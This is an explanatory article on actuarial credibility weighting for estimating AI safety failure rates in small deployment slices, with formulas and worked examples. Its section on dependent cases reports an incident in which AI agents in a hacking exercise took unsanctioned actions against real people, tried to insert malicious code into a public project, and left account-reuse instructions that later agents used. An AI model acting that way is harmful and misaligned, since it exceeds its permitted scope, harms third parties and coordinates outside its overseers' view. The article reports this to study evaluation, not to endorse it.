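# Credibility weighting for AI safety estimates on small deployment slices

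## Estimating rare failures in small slices

Credibility weighting estimates a rate in a small group by combining the group's own short record with a broader one that also covers similar groups. Actuaries developed it in the 1910s to price insurance for small employers. The same arithmetic suits evaluating AI systems, where people often want to know a system's failure rate in one narrow part of its use but have only a few dozen test results from that part.

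A slice is a part of a system's use that gets its own estimate, such as one language, one kind of task, one software version, or a combination like medical questions in Swahili. A graded case is an input and the system's response to it, which a person or another model has marked as a failure or not. The slice's failure rate is the share of all its cases, graded or not, in which the system does what the evaluation counts as unsafe. The great majority of cases are never graded, so an evaluator can only estimate this rate.

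### Why evaluators report rates by slice

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines "disaggregated evaluation" as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. It illustrates the need for this with 100 test cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong has an overall accuracy of 90% but an accuracy of zero for group B. The paper is mostly about face recognition, with groups based on race, gender and skin tone, but the same arithmetic applies to other systems and groupings.

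Combinations of slices also need their own estimates. Gender Shades, a study cited by Barocas and colleagues, found that three commercial gender classifiers had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall. Similarly, a model can do well in Swahili and on medical questions but still do poorly on medical questions in Swahili.

Language models can behave quite differently from one language to the next. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 Indic languages and found that safety judgments agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint test by a group of government AI safety institutes, which covered two open-weight models, ten languages and five harm categories. In Kiswahili (Swahili), the two models' results differed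 by up to 31 percentage points, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, but an even split across the fifty combinations of language and harm would leave little more than a hundred prompts for each.

The six-slice example, an invented data set, shows the difficulty on a small scale. The standard errors in the last column measure how much chance affects each estimate, in a sense explained below.

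| Slice | Failures / graded cases | Slice's own rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English general | 40 / 4,000 | 1.00% | 0.16 |
| English medical | 15 / 1,000 | 1.50% | 0.38 |
| Spanish general | 12 / 1,000 | 1.20% | 0.34 |
| Coding agent | 15 / 500 | 3.00% | 0.76 |
| Swahili general | 4 / 100 | 4.00% | 1.96 |
| Swahili medical | 0 / 40 | 0.00% | 0 (by formula) |
| All slices | 86 / 6,640 | 1.30% | 0.14 |

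The English general slice supplies 60% of the graded cases, so the overall failure rate of 1.30% mostly reflects results in English. The overall rate also depends on the mix of slices in the test set. If Swahili makes up a larger share of real use than of the test, the failure rate in real use could be well above 1.30%, even if every number in the table is correct.

### The direct estimate and its error

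The third column holds the direct estimates. A direct estimate is the failure rate computed using only the slice's own graded cases, as the number of failures divided by the number of cases. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the standard approach to disaggregated evaluation. Its main advantage is that it is unbiased, meaning that over many repeated samples the estimates average out to the true rate.

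That merit depends on how the evaluator chose the cases. They should form a probability sample, meaning that every case in the slice had a known, nonzero chance of selection. The plain proportion is enough unless those chances were unequal, in which case the evaluator has to weight each graded case by the inverse of its chance. Prompts that testers wrote to provoke failures are not a probability sample of ordinary use, and no later calculation can make them one. The six-slice example assumes simple random sampling within every slice.

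Even a perfect sample leaves chance error. The standard error is the typical size of that error over repeated samples, and for a proportion it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the failure rate and n the number of graded cases. Evaluators do not know p, so they put the direct estimate in its place. For English general the formula gives 0.16 percentage points, against a rate of 1.00%. For Swahili general it gives 1.96 points against a rate of 4.00%, so that the error is half as large as the thing measured. Since n stands under a square root, halving the error takes four times the data.

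Some kinds of estimate are biased, and the standard error doesn't capture bias, so the mean squared error is a better measure for comparing them. It is the average squared distance between an estimate and the true rate, and it equals the estimate's variance plus the square of its bias, which is how far off the estimate is on average. A direct estimate has no bias, so its mean squared error is the standard error squared, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

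Rare failures make all this worse, because the error relative to the rate is usually what matters. In *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary* (1914), the American actuary Albert Mowbray calculated how many workers an insurer must observe to have a 90% chance of an accident count within 10% of its expected value. Temporary disability, which he put at 5.52% of workers a year, required 4,605 workers. Fatal accidents, at 0.06%, required 448,264. By his formula, a failure rate of 1.30% requires about 20,500 graded cases, which is three times the size of the whole six-slice example and about 500 times the size of the Swahili medical slice.

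Slices also shrink faster than one expects as attributes are added. In Herlihy and colleagues' evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients, 2,689 were female, 620 were female and over 80, and 6 were female, over 80 and Hispanic. Of the 32 subgroups by gender, age and race or ethnicity, 8 had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. Analysts commonly drop such subgroups or merge them into "other", which leaves the report with no estimate for the people it was meant to find.

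### What zero failures show

The last slice in the table had no failures in 40 cases, so the formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/40) = 0, as if we were certain that the true failure rate is zero. This is the worst case of a more general problem. The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which is a result about large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that these error bars are usually much too narrow on small evaluations.

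A better way to treat zero observed failures is to ask which failure rates could easily have produced that result. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. Any rate above that would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n an upper 95% confidence bound, and the shortcut is known as the "rule of three".

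For 0 failures in 40 cases, the rule gives 7.5% and the exact calculation gives 7.2%. The Swahili medical slice could therefore have a failure rate of about 7%, more than five times the overall rate, and still show no failures in 40 cases. At 4%, the rate seen in Swahili general, 40 cases would contain no failures about 20% of the time, and at 1.30%, about 59% of the time. Forty cases without a failure rule out a very high rate, such as 20%, but cannot distinguish a slice that is as safe as English from one that is several times worse.

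In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who were reporting zero deaths or zero complications in their own series of more than 30 patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule is also used in drug safety for subgroups by age and gender.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a zero of this kind from a small experiment. Its 75 prompts drew no unsafe responses in English, but the same prompts drew between 5 and 8 in each of five other languages, or 35 in 375 overall. An automatic classifier graded the responses and no native speakers checked them, so the counts are somewhat uncertain. Taken at face value, they suggest that English is safer than the other five languages combined. If all six shared one rate and the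 cases were independent, none of the 35 failures would be in English only about once in 800 experiments. But the English rate could still be 4% (3/75), and the counts don't show that the other five languages differ from one another, since their spread, from 6.7% to 10.7%, is about what chance alone would produce with 75 cases each.

An upper bound shows how high a failure rate could plausibly be, but it is a poor substitute for an estimate in further calculations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate gives a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. Using an average that also drew on expert opinion about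 the test gives 5.3%. The upper bound was a cautious figure for the test's error rate, but it made the disorder seem less likely.

### Two simple answers and a blend

The direct estimate for Swahili medical is 0%, which would give it a lower failure rate than English general, a slice with a hundred times as many graded cases. Reporting the overall rate of 1.30% for all six slices would ignore evidence that they differ. At that rate, the coding agent would have had about 6.5 failures in 500 cases, but it had 15. Chance alone would produce 15 or more failures less than once in 300 tries.

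Insurers faced this problem in the 1910s when setting workers' compensation premiums for trades and firms with little accident history. In *The Determination of Pure Premiums for Minor Classifications* (1915), Mowbray complained that rate-makers were in effect throwing away the data of small classes, and proposed combining those classes with similar ones. In *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), Albert Whitney described a balance between a firm's own record and that of its class, in which the firm's record counts for more as the firm grows.

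Whitney's balance, in words that fit any slice, is:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × complement.

The own rate is the direct estimate. Actuaries blend it with a broader estimate, called the complement, which here is the overall rate. The credibility weight, Z, is a number between 0 and 1. The formula gives the direct estimate when Z = 1 and the complement when Z = 0.

Winkler and colleagues work through a medical example that takes this form, though they derive it differently. An old contrast agent for X-rays is known to cause a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new agent has caused none in 167. The direct estimate is zero and the rule of three gives 1.8%, twelve times the old risk, and neither is a sensible basis for choosing between the agents. Winkler and colleagues started from the old agent's risk, gave it the weight of 28 patients' worth of evidence, and arrived at 0.022%.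 That is a blend with Z = 167/195, or 0.86. The 28 came from a judgment about how different the new agent was likely to be, so a different judgment would have produced a different estimate.

Suppose Z = 0.3 for Swahili medical, a value chosen only for illustration. The blended estimate is then 0.3 × 0% + 0.7 × 1.30% = 0.91%. Whether blending is more accurate than using either rate alone depends on how large its errors would be over many samples of 40 cases, which depends on the slice's unknown true rate. The table below gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, for three possible true rates, treating the overall rate as fixed at 1.30%.

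| True rate in the slice | Direct estimate | Overall rate | Blend with Z = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 3% | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 7% | 4.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

When the slice's true failure rate is 3%, the overall rate is less than half that, but it is still closer on average than the direct estimate from the slice's own 40 cases. The blend is more accurate than either because it removes most of the direct estimate's scatter and adds only part of the overall rate's bias. When the true rate is 7%, the blend is slightly less accurate than the direct estimate, and most of its errors make the slice look safer than it is.

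An evaluator cannot tell from forty cases without a failure which row of the table applies. To choose Z, the evaluator therefore needs information from outside the slice, namely how much the true rates vary between slices, which can be estimated from all the slices together. The evaluator also needs some reason to think that Swahili medical resembles the other slices, and what is already known about the system's training in Swahili may be a reason to think that it does not.

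## How the credibility weight is computed

Whitney's formula does not specify how large Z should be. For decades American actuaries set it by rules based on the size of the account, and the results were good enough that theorists looked for a proof. Hans Bühlmann gave the one that textbooks still use in *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967). In his proof, Z depends on the variance of single cases within a slice and the variance of the true rates across slices.

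### Deriving the weight

Let θ be a slice's true failure rate and X its direct estimate from n graded cases. In Bühlmann's model, θ varies randomly across slices with mean μ and variance a, and the graded cases within a slice vary randomly around θ. Each case counts as 1 if it is a failure and 0 otherwise, so its variance around θ is θ(1 − θ). The average of this variance over slices is s². Since X is the mean of n cases, its variance around θ is s²/n on average over slices.

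Bühlmann considered every estimate of the form c + bX, where b and c are fixed numbers, and looked for the pair with the smallest expected squared error. The error splits into two parts:

c + bX − θ = b(X − θ) + [c − (1 − b)θ].

The first part is the direct estimate's sampling error, scaled by b. The second part comes from the slice's being different from the average slice, and more data from the slice would not reduce it for a given b. Since X is right on average whatever θ happens to be, the two parts are uncorrelated, and their expected squares simply add up:

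expected squared error = b²s²/n + (1 − b)²a + [c − (1 − b)μ]².

Only the last term contains c, and choosing c = (1 − b)μ makes it zero. The estimate is then bX + (1 − b)μ, which is Whitney's blend, with b as the credibility weight and the mean of the slice rates as the complement. The other two terms pull b in opposite directions. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives bs²/n = (1 − b)a, and therefore

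Z = a/(a + s²/n) = n/(n + K), where K = s²/a.

K is the credibility coefficient, a term also used in *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025). It is measured in cases, and a slice with K graded cases gets a weight of one half. K is large when individual cases are noisy or when slices are similar, and a slice then needs many graded cases before its own rate should get much weight.

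Substituting this Z into the expected squared error gives Z × s²/n, compared with s²/n for the direct estimate alone. Blending therefore reduces the error most for slices with the smallest weights. For a slice with a weight of 0.2, it reduces the mean squared error to one fifth, on average.

The proof uses only means and variances. Bühlmann pointed out that it assumes no particular type of distribution, either for the cases within a slice or for the rates across slices. The textbook chapter *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* contrasts this with the older rules based on sample size, which rely on a normal approximation.

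The formula does assume that the cases within a slice are independent and share one mean, and that the true rates of all the slices come from a single distribution. The second is a large assumption for someone who already knows that developers trained the system on far more English than Swahili. The "expected" error that the formula minimises is an average over that whole distribution, so the formula guarantees nothing about the error on any particular slice, least of all one with an unusual rate.

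### Unequal exposure

Insurance accounts change size from year to year, but Bühlmann's first model did not allow for this. In 1970 he and E. Straub added weights for exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which a loss could occur. If a batch of data has m units of exposure, its average has variance s²/m around the true rate. The derivation is otherwise the same, with total exposure replacing n.

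The textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* includes a problem about a business that had 9, 12 and 15 vehicles in three successive years, with 5, 4 and 4 claims. Across policyholders, the yearly claim rate per vehicle has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05. Claims follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so s² is 0.5 and K is 0.5/0.05 = 10 vehicle-years. The business has 36 vehicle-years of exposure, so its weight is 36/(36 + 10) = 0.78. Blending its own rate of 13/36 = 0.36 claims per vehicle with the overall mean of 0.5 gives 0.39.

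With graded cases, exposure is the number of cases. Slice i then gets the weight Zᵢ = nᵢ/(nᵢ + K), where nᵢ is its number of cases and K is the same for every slice. For an agent that works for hours at a time, hours of operation might be a better unit of exposure if failures arise in proportion to them.

### The same weight from Bayes' rule

Someone willing to assume more can start from a full probability model. Suppose that the slices' true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β). After x failures in n cases, Bayes' rule gives another beta distribution, with mean

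(α + x)/(α + β + n).

This estimate blends x/n and α/(α + β), giving the slice's own rate weight n/(n + α + β). It is Bühlmann's formula with K = α + β. For a beta distribution, the average of θ(1 − θ) is αβ/[(α + β)(α + β + 1)] and the variance of θ is αβ/[(α + β)²(α + β + 1)]. K is the first divided by the second, which equals α + β.

The gamma-Poisson model gives the same weight formula for counts per unit of exposure. If the true rates follow a gamma distribution with mean α/β and variance α/β², and failures follow a Poisson distribution, the Bayesian estimate after x failures in n units is (α + x)/(β + n). Here s² is α/β, so K = (α/β)/(α/β²) = β, and again Z = n/(n + K).

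In these models, the complement counts for as much as K extra cases that failed at the average rate. Winkler and colleagues judged that the old contrast agent's record was worth 28 patients of evidence on the new one, which amounts to choosing K = 28.

Actuaries call credibility "exact" when the blend equals the Bayesian answer. In *Credible Means are exact Bayesian for Exponential Families* (1974), William Jewell argued that this holds for simple exponential families of distributions paired with their natural priors. His *Regularity Conditions for Exact Credibility* corrected that claim, which was slightly too strong, and set out the conditions it needs. Kaas, Dannenburg and Goovaerts extended the theorem to the Bühlmann–Straub model in *Exact Credibility for Weighted Observations*. An evaluator counting failures can rely on the beta-binomial and gamma-Poisson cases without these details.

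Outside such models, the blend is only the best linear approximation to the Bayesian answer, and the difference can be large. Suppose that 95% of slices fail 1% of the time and the other 5% fail 15% of the time. The mean is 1.7%, K is 17, and a slice with 40 cases gets a weight of 0.70. If the slice shows no failures, the blend is 0.5%, although no slice has a rate below 1%. If it shows four failures, the blend is 7.5%, but Bayes' rule gives 13.8%, because four failures in 40 make it very likely that the slice is one of those with the 15% rate. An evaluator who suspects a few very unsafe slices among many safe ones should therefore be wary of a linear formula, even if s² and a are correct.

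Bühlmann doubted that a small squared error was enough to justify an estimate. He added a condition, which he credited to his colleague Paul Thyrion, that the premiums for risks with the same observed record should cover the claims of that group. For slices, this means that the estimates for all those with zero failures in 40 cases should match their true failure rates on average. The full Bayesian estimate satisfies the condition if its model is right. The linear blend satisfies it wherever credibility is exact, but not in the two-rate example.

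### Estimating the variances

Everything so far takes s², a and μ as given. Bühlmann noted in 1967 that the problem of estimating the two variances from data "has not yet been attacked". Actuaries have since settled on estimators that need no assumption about distributions, and *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* sets them out. For graded cases in r slices, N cases in all, with pᵢ the direct estimate in slice i and p̄ the overall rate, they become

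s² = Σ nᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (N − r)

a = [Σ nᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)² − (r − 1)s²] / (N − Σnᵢ²/N).

The first formula pools the scatter of single cases around their own slice's rate. The second starts with the scatter of the direct estimates around the overall rate. Part of that scatter is sampling error, which would appear even if every slice had the same true rate. Subtracting (r − 1)s², the amount expected from chance alone, leaves the part attributed to true differences between slices. The denominator corrects for unequal slice sizes.

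In the six-slice example, the sum in the first formula is 84.62. Dividing it by 6,640 − 6 gives s² = 0.01276. The sum in the second formula is 0.2651, and chance accounts for 5 × 0.01276 = 0.0638 of it. Dividing the remaining 0.2014 by 3,890 gives a = 0.0000518. The square root of a, 0.72 percentage points, is the typical distance of a slice's true rate from the mean. The credibility coefficient is K = 0.01276/0.0000518, or about 246 cases.

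The complement, μ, also needs an estimate. A better estimate than the overall rate of 1.30% is an average of the slices' direct estimates, each weighted by its credibility weight, which is proportional to how precisely that slice's estimate measures the common mean. The overall rate weights slices by their number of cases, so English general, with 4,000 cases, has 60% of the weight. Those cases measure the English general rate precisely, but that rate is only one draw from the distribution of slices. Credibility weighting reduces English general's share to 26% and raises the estimate of μ to 1.72%.

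| Slice | Graded cases | Direct estimate | Z | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English general | 4,000 | 1.00% | 0.94 | 1.04% |
| English medical | 1,000 | 1.50% | 0.80 | 1.54% |
| Spanish general | 1,000 | 1.20% | 0.80 | 1.30% |
| Coding agent | 500 | 3.00% | 0.67 | 2.58% |
| Swahili general | 100 | 4.00% | 0.29 | 2.38% |
| Swahili medical | 40 | 0.00% | 0.14 | 1.48% |

When the complement is the credibility-weighted mean, multiplying each blended rate by its slice's number of cases and adding the results always gives the number of failures observed, here 86. This is a quick check on such a table. It also means blending moves failures between slices without changing their total.

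The estimates for the large slices hardly change. Swahili medical goes from the lowest rate in the table to one above English general and Spanish general, because forty clean cases are weak evidence against a mean of 1.72%. Swahili general had the highest direct estimate but now ranks below the coding agent, whose 3.00% rate is based on five times as many cases. This new order may be wrong, because if the system really is weak in Swahili, blending has lowered the only estimate that showed it.

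If the estimates of s², a and μ are correct, the typical error for a slice of 40 cases, averaged over slices, is 1.79 percentage points for the direct estimate, 0.72 for the complement alone and 0.67 for the blend. Most of the improvement for Swahili medical therefore comes from the other slices. For that slice, the blend is more accurate than the direct estimate if the true rate is between about 0.5% and 6.1%.

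### Too few slices to pin down a

The example has 6,640 cases but only six slices, and the number of slices limits how precisely a can be estimated. Even if the evaluator knew the six true rates exactly, they would still be a sample of six from the distribution whose variance is a. If that distribution were normal, a 90% interval for a would run from 0.45 to 4.4 times the estimate, and the corresponding interval for K would run from 56 to 546. The real uncertainty is greater because the evaluator sees only noisy estimates of the six rates.

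The blended rates vary less than K does. With the complement held at 1.72%, that range of K puts Swahili medical between 1.0% and 1.6%, and Swahili general between 2.1% and 3.2%. The weight matters more for Swahili general because its own rate is further from the complement. The blend for any slice is easy to recompute at both ends of a plausible range for K, and seeing both results is more useful to readers than a second decimal place.

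A single slice can also contribute more than half of the observed scatter between slices, as the coding agent does here. Without the coding agent, the same formulas give a K of 588, and the weight of Swahili medical falls from 0.14 to 0.06. The weight given to forty medical questions in Swahili therefore depends heavily on how often a coding agent misbehaved, which makes sense only if both slices belong to one family.

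More slices help with this, but one K may still not suit them all. Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, fitted the Bühlmann–Straub model to 96 American insurers of commercial vehicles, using premium volume as the exposure. The pooled K was 17,547. Morris then split the companies into three groups by size and fitted each separately, which gave a K of 577 for the small companies, 9,163 for the middle group and 51,360 for the large ones. A typical small company got a weight of 0.16 with the pooled K and 0.85 with its group's K.

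The consequences showed up in two later years of data that Morris had held back. Among small companies, actual results differed by about four points for each one-point difference in predictions, so the model had pulled the small companies much too close to the average. This result comes from one line of insurance in one country, and in a second line that Morris tried, all the models performed about equally well. But slices of AI use also differ enormously in size, and the large ones dominate a pooled estimate.

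Morris also objects that the formula gives Z as a single number, without a range. Readers can't tell whether a weight of 0.45 rests on a long, stable record or on three erratic years. A Bayesian version that puts a distribution on the parameter a as well yields a range for each weight, but it requires choosing that distribution, and with six slices the choice will affect the results.

### Negative estimates of a

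Although a is a variance, its estimate can be negative because the estimator is a difference. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* includes an exercise where this happens. One policyholder has 3, 0 and 0 claims in three years, and another has 3, 0 and 3. Their averages are 1 and 2, which have a variance of 0.5. The yearly variance for each policyholder is 3, so a three-year average has a variance of 3/3 = 1 from chance alone. The estimate of a is therefore 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

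According to the chapter, the method cannot produce the values needed in such a case. The usual fix is to set a to zero, which makes K infinite and every Z zero. Every slice then gets the overall rate, even one with 4,000 cases.

The six-slice example is close to this case. If the coding agent had failed 7 times instead of 15, and Swahili general twice instead of four times, the estimate of a would be −0.000005, and the patched method would report 1.14% for all six slices. Reporting that single rate as a finding of no difference would be a mistake, because if Swahili general had a true rate of 3%, it would still produce two failures or fewer in 100 cases about 42% of the time. A negative estimate means that sampling error is too large, relative to the differences between slices, for this method to measure them.

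A better response is to bring in outside information, which is unavoidable when the data at hand cannot settle the question. The same chapter notes that actuaries sometimes choose K by judgment, trading responsiveness against stability. An evaluator could also take K from an earlier version of the system or from a similar benchmark with more slices. A Bayesian model with a prior on a gives a similar result, because averaging over plausible positive values of a leaves every slice some weight of its own.

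### The zero-count trap

Some versions of the formula give each slice its own sampling variance instead of the pooled s²/n. This seems reasonable, since a slice with a 4% failure rate does have noisier cases than one with a 1% rate. The weight becomes

Zᵢ = a / [a + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ],

with the direct estimate standing in for the unknown true rate. For Swahili medical pᵢ is zero, so the estimated variance is zero and the weight is exactly 1. The slice with the least data gets full credibility, and its blended failure rate is 0%.

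If the slice had 1 failure in 40 instead of none, the direct estimate would be 2.5%. With a and the complement unchanged, the weight would drop from 1 to 0.08 and the blend would rise from 0% to 1.78%. With the pooled variance, the same extra failure would move the estimate from 1.48% to 1.83%, which is a much more sensible response to one case.

The weights of slices other than the one with zero failures are also distorted. Since p(1 − p) rises with p when failures are rare, a slice whose sample happens to contain fewer failures than expected looks precise and gets too much weight, while one with more gets too little. In the six-slice example, with a unchanged, the weight of the coding agent falls from 0.67 to 0.47 and that of Swahili general from 0.29 to 0.12. The weighted mean used as the complement falls from 1.72% to 1.21%, and the estimate for Swahili general falls from 2.38% to 1.54%.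 Because the method systematically favours low observed rates, its errors mostly make failure rates look too low, which is the wrong direction for a safety estimate.

Using the pooled s² avoids estimating a variance from a slice with no failures. The standard error for Swahili medical becomes √(0.01276/40), or 1.79 percentage points, instead of the zero in the first table. A beta-binomial count model also avoids the problem. With K at 246 and a mean of 1.72%, it starts each slice with the equivalent of 4.24 failures in 246 cases. Adding 40 cases without failures gives 4.24 in 286, or 1.48%, the same estimate as before.

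The pooled variance s² is probably too small for the typical slice, because English general dominates it and has a low rate. A beta distribution with a mean of 1.72% and the estimated a would have a K of 326 instead of 246. The difference has little effect in this example, moving the Swahili medical estimate from 1.48% to 1.53%. It would matter more if the largest slice were much safer than the rest.

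### Dependent cases

All of these formulas treat each of the n cases as independent evidence. An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows how wrong this assumption can be. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which several AI models worked as agents with open internet access. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' misuse filters. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project.

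Those 19 actions came from 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI states that the 19 "were not separate incidents" and traces most of them to one sustained line of activity by one agent. Counting actions would therefore overstate the evidence about how often such behaviour occurs. Nine runs in 43 is a better summary for Mythos 5, though it comes from a test with unusual permissions and is weak evidence about ordinary use.

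More familiar test sets have the same problem in a milder form. Several turns may come from one conversation, or a hundred prompts from ten templates with a few words changed. If the cases come in groups of m, and any two cases in a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the direct estimate is

(s²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.25, it equals 2, so a thousand cases carry as much information as five hundred independent ones. Bühlmann anticipated this adjustment, remarking that one could easily drop the independence assumption by replacing s²/n with some other function of n.

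An evaluator who ignores the dependence overstates n. The evaluator also overstates a, because some of the extra scatter in the direct estimates is mistaken for true differences between slices. Both errors raise Z. If the design effect were 2 throughout the six-slice example, the part of the scatter due to chance would double from 0.064 to 0.128. The estimate of a would fall to 0.0000354, and K, measured in actual cases, would rise from 246 to 721. The weight of Swahili general would drop from 0.29 to 0.12, and its blended rate from 2.38% to 1.89%. At a design effect of about 4.2, chance would explain all the differences between the slices, and the estimate of a would reach zero.

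The Bühlmann–Straub estimators can account for correlation between cases in the same batch. In their original form, they estimate s² from the scatter between an account's yearly averages, each weighted by its exposure. An evaluator can treat each conversation, template or run as a batch that takes the place of a year, and compute s² from the scatter between batches in the same slice. Any correlation within batches then shows up as a larger s², and the formulas for a and Z need no other change. The method requires several batches in at least some slices and a record of which batch each case belongs to.

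Comparing batches within a slice cannot reveal errors that the whole slice shares. If an automatic grader misreads Swahili, for example, every Swahili case carries the same error. Suppose such errors typically shift a slice's measured rate by 0.36 percentage points, and the true value of a is 0.0000518. The correct weight could then never exceed 0.80, even with a million graded cases, but the estimated weight would keep rising towards 1 as more cases were graded.

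Batches can also contaminate one another. In the AISI test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. So even the runs were not independent, and treating each run as a batch would still overstate the evidence. An evaluator cannot work out from the counts how much the later runs depended on the earlier ones, so the test itself has to prevent runs from accessing anything earlier runs left behind.

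## How finely the system's use can be divided

The six slices in the example are one way to divide the system's use. An evaluator could also split Spanish by country, or separate questions about drug doses from other medical questions. Finer slices contain cases that are more alike, so a failure rate for dosage questions in Swahili describes those questions better than the rate for all Swahili use. But each finer slice also has fewer graded cases, which makes its direct estimate noisier. If the slices are fine enough, the overall rate is more accurate for a typical slice than the slice's direct estimate.

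### The break-even point

Suppose an evaluator divides N graded cases evenly into m slices. Each slice has N/m cases, so the mean squared error of its direct estimate is s² divided by N/m, or ms²/N.

The alternative is to use the overall rate for every slice. Part of its error comes from real differences between slices, since the average squared distance of the m true rates from their own mean is expected to be a(m − 1)/m. The rest is the sampling error of the overall rate, s²/N. The direct estimates are therefore more accurate on average when

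ms²/N < a(m − 1)/m + s²/N.

Subtracting s²/N from both sides and dividing by m − 1 leaves s²/N < a/m, which is the same as

N/m > s²/a = K.

The slices' own rates are better estimates than the overall rate exactly when each slice has more than K cases. With K at about 246, the 6,640 cases in the example would support up to 26 equal slices. Since the plausible range for K ran from 56 to 546, the real limit could be anywhere from 12 to 118 slices.

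Blending gives a lower mean squared error than either the direct estimate or the mean alone. If the mean of the slice rates is known, the blend's error is Z × s²/n, or equivalently a × K/(n + K), compared with s²/n for the direct estimate and a for the mean alone. The table gives the root mean squared errors in percentage points for 6,640 cases, with s² and a held at their estimated values.

| Equal slices | Cases in each | Direct estimates | Overall rate | Blend |
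|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,107 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 27 | 246 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 60 | 111 | 1.07 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 166 | 40 | 1.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Estimating the mean adds only about 0.01 points to the last column. So blending doesn't become worse than the alternatives at any number of slices, but with enough slices it stops being very informative. With 166 slices of 40 cases, each slice's own record gets a weight of 0.14, so the report would mostly repeat one number with small adjustments.

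The table also uses the same a however the evaluator draws the slices, though a probably changes with the division. Dividing by something that affects failures raises a and lowers K, which makes smaller slices worthwhile. Dividing by something irrelevant leaves fewer cases in each slice without revealing any useful difference. For example, if an evaluator split English general by day of the week, each day would have about 571 cases. The weight would fall from 0.94 to 0.70, and the typical error would rise from 0.17 points to 0.40. Blending each day with English general instead of the overall mean would avoid most of this loss of accuracy.

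The same algebra shows when to split a slice. If a slice of n cases is divided into two equal halves, separate direct estimates are better than a shared one only if the halves' true rates differ by more than 2s/√n, which is about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 cases. The Spanish general slice, at 1.20%, would need rates of about 0.85% in one half and 1.55% in the other. An evaluator who expects a smaller difference should leave the slice whole or blend the halves.

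### Limited-fluctuation credibility

Limited-fluctuation credibility is an older actuarial method for deciding how much data is enough. It gives a group's own rate full weight once there is enough data for the rate to be stable, and partial weight below that. *Assessing credibility of predictive models* (Kullowatz, 2018) derives the usual standard for a proportion.

Let q be the true failure rate. The direct estimate should fall within a fraction k of q with 90% probability. In large samples it falls within 1.645 standard errors of q 90% of the time, so the requirement is

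kq ≥ 1.645 × √(q(1 − q)/n).

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

nq ≥ (1.645/k)² × (1 − q).

The left side is the expected number of failures. With k at 5%, the right side is 1,082 × (1 − q), which is close to 1,082 when failures are rare. This is the source of the actuaries' figure of 1,082 events. Mowbray's 1914 calculation allowed an error of 10%, which requires only a quarter as many events. For a 1% failure rate, the 5% standard requires about 107,000 graded cases, sixteen times as many as in the whole six-slice example.

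Below the standard for full credibility, actuaries commonly use a square-root rule. They choose Z so that Z times the direct estimate fluctuates no more than a fully credible estimate would. Since the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, this requires Z/√n = 1/√F, where F is the number of cases needed for full credibility. Then Z = √(n/F), which in practice is √(number of failures/1,082).

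| Slice | Failures | Z, square-root rule | Z, variance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| English general | 40 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| English medical | 15 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Spanish general | 12 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Coding agent | 15 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Swahili general | 4 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Swahili medical | 0 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Even the 86 failures in all six slices together would get a weight of only 0.28, so it is unclear what the evaluator should blend them with.

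The two methods differ so much because the square-root rule ignores the complement. It compares the direct estimate's sampling error with a fixed tolerance, so Swahili general gets 0.06 whether the other slices are nearly identical to it or very different. The variance-based method compares that error with a, the variance between slices. If a were ten times as large, the overall mean would predict any one slice poorly, and the weight of Swahili general would rise from 0.29 to 0.80. A slice reaches a weight of one half at about 4 expected failures under the variance-based method (1.72% of 246 cases) and at about 271 under the square-root rule.

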